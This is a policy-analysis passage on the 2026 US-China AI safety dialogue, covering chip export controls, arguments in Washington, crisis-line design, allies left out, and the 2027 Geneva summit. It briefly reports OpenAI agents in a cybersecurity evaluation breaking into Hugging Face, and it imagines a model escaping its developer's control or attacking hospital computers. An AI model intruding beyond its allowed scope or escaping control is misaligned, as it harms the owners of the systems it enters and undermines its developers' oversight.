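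Chip controls are harder to keep separate from the talks. Bessent insisted that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he argued that American companies staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that Washington wanted warnings from China while working to slow it down. American and Soviet officials faced a similar tension during the Cold War, but they were protecting themselves from weapons that both sides already had.

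An alleged spying case damaged the talks less than the researcher's arrest had damaged the British debate in 2023. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the meeting, amid allegations that a Chinese woman close to him was a spy. Beijing has denied the allegations. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted that the scandal would "be in the room" whatever was on the agenda (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had not discussed the scandal.

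### The argument in Washington

Some former US officials support the talks because, in their view, safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Their support has little to do with trusting Beijing. Alicia Kearns had made the same argument for inviting China to Bletchley. The argument is stronger for a working dialogue than for a summit, where delegates mostly read prepared speeches. But the Americans would also be answering questions, and the country that is ahead usually has more to reveal.

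Other arguments for the talks came from the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a real example of the kind of incident for which a crisis line might be useful. If agents from an American company attacked computers in China, Beijing might mistake the attack for a US government operation. A prompt call explaining that it was an accident and how to stop it could prevent retaliation. This is presumably what Bessent meant by a misunderstanding between two systems. The argument holds even if China is not well-intentioned, as long as it prefers to avoid a needless conflict.

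ChinaTechNews also reported that the September agreement came after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. The administration disliked regulation, so a dialogue may have been a relatively easy way to respond.

Sceptics of the talks start from the view that AI is a contest between the two countries. In June Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI, and Senator Jim Banks joined him in warning that China was eroding the American lead. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of Banks's office, reports their remarks. They were speaking about the race, not the dialogue, which had yet to meet, but anyone who sees the contest that way will have little patience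 with talks that slow American companies or loosen controls on chips.

Banks and Mast had both already tried to limit chip sales. Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. After Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, Mast introduced a bill to let Congress block such exports. Their worry that the president might concede chip sales in a wider deal therefore had some basis before the AI talks began. The evidence so far suggests he won't, because the administration tightened the controls just before Shenzhen, but that will be tested if China makes its cooperation on safety depend on relaxing them.

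In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, found few major new deals from the May summit and thought strategic competition was unchanged. It saw future meetings as a way to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks. This is scepticism about what talks can achieve more than a case against holding them, since an incident channel is one way to limit risks. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, consulted specialists for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were also uncertain how much the newly announced channels would deliver.

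Another worry is that Beijing might use safety talks to gain time for its own AI development, as Drexel warned in 2023. The lack of any reported session of officials in November will not reassure people who share that worry, but Washington could equally be responsible for the slow progress. The United States also loses little time by talking unless its companies pause during the talks, which nobody has asked them to do.

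China can use the dialogue for propaganda even if the talks achieve nothing. In May its foreign ministry described the two countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together to improve AI governance, which raises China's standing and presents the American government as its partner. Truss had feared that a seat at Bletchley would have this effect. China probably gains more standing from the dialogue, where it is Washington's only counterpart, than from a summit with dozens of participants.

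American politics may decide how long the experiment lasts. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the changing balance in Washington, the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the tests of the truce with China. The Democrats won control of Congress in November's midterm elections, so Mast will lose his chairmanship in January. Warren's support for the chip bill suggests that pressure over exports will continue under the new majority.

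### What two governments can do that a summit cannot

The main advantage of a direct line is speed. The summits take place about once a year, in public, and their declarations take months to negotiate. If a model escapes its developer's control, the government concerned may want to tell its rival the same day, confidentially and without asking 80 other governments to approve the wording. The United States and China are also home to nearly all the companies whose models could cause such an emergency.

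The September texts still leave much work to be done compared with Cold War arrangements. They provide for a line but do not specify what each side must report. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 signed a further agreement that set out what each had to report, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported in October on a Brookings Institution discussion of how the dialogue might work in practice.

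An AI incident would be harder to define than a nuclear one. A nuclear detonation is unmistakable, but a company might need weeks to establish whether a model acted on its own, followed a criminal's instructions or malfunctioned. American officials could also fail to warn Beijing because no company had told them of an incident. California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but there is no general federal requirement.

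A crisis line is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Sceptics can fairly cite this against any new crisis line. AI incidents may be easier to discuss, because a government has good reason to listen to a warning about another country's failed model. It has less reason to call about a failure of its own, which might be embarrassing or reveal how advanced its companies are.

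The more serious limitation is that the talks leave out other countries. Sweden detected radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet Union had announced the accident, and governments afterwards adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any state the fallout might reach. The American and Chinese texts contain nothing similar. If a Chinese model began attacking hospital computers in France, China would have a direct line to the United States but no agreed duty to notify France. The dialogue also makes no provision for independent scientists, or for smaller countries that use both powers' models and have no influence over either.

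Asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be an adequate framework for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The allies outside

Britain, the EU and Japan seem to have said very little in public about being left out of the talks, so any account of their reactions has to rely mainly on their interests and what they were doing at the time. They had little reason to complain publicly, since all had urged the great powers to take AI risks seriously, and a reliable line of communication between Washington and Beijing would also make their own citizens a little safer.

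Britain has lost the most diplomatically, because Washington and Beijing no longer need it as the bridge that Scott Singer had hoped it could be. It also has a stake in Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, because the Americans learned some of what they know about testing in joint work with British colleagues. London would presumably want to be consulted before Washington shared any of that knowledge with Beijing.

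The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These reports could warn the EU without help from Washington or Beijing, at least about models offered in Europe. The law is less useful for learning about failures inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, which the channel between the two governments might reveal first.

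Europeans also have broader reasons to be uneasy about deals between great powers. Trump and Xi met with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three leaders, and Trump had said he wanted to discuss the war in Ukraine. AI was a small part of those two days, but the setting would remind a government in Warsaw or Berlin that Washington can negotiate about European security without Europeans present.

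In 1971 Richard Nixon gave Japan almost no notice before announcing that he would visit China, and Japanese diplomats still call this a "shock". Japan's own relations with Beijing deteriorated in November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, so Japan is unlikely to get its own crisis line with Beijing soon. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in the same conversation in which they discussed AI, so Japanese officials have reason to watch whether progress on one issue affects the other.

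All three continued to work on AI safety elsewhere that autumn, through the G7 and the network of institutes. That work may be the closest thing to a considered response. If a group of allies had its own definition of a serious incident, it could offer that definition to Washington before the United States and China agree on one. The group would then have some influence over a channel that, among its members, only the United States can use.

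### Geneva in June 2027

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, and Geneva hosted the 2024 talks between American and Chinese officials. The Swiss have less reason than Britain had to keep China out of some sessions. They will also find it hard to justify excluding Beijing from a discussion it is already having with Washington.

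Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced whom it will send. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a boycott by either would be a change of course. The seniority of their delegations is much harder to predict. China has sent officials ranging from a vice minister to a vice premier, and American interest has depended heavily on the agenda. If the Swiss propose strong language on global rules, they may lose American participation, but a text as mild as New Delhi's would give neither country much reason to send senior officials.

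The direct talks have made a seat at the Geneva summit less important to Washington and Beijing, which no longer need the summit in order to meet. Other governments may need it more, since it could be their first opportunity to ask the Americans and Chinese together what they count as an AI incident and whether they will tell anyone else when one happens.
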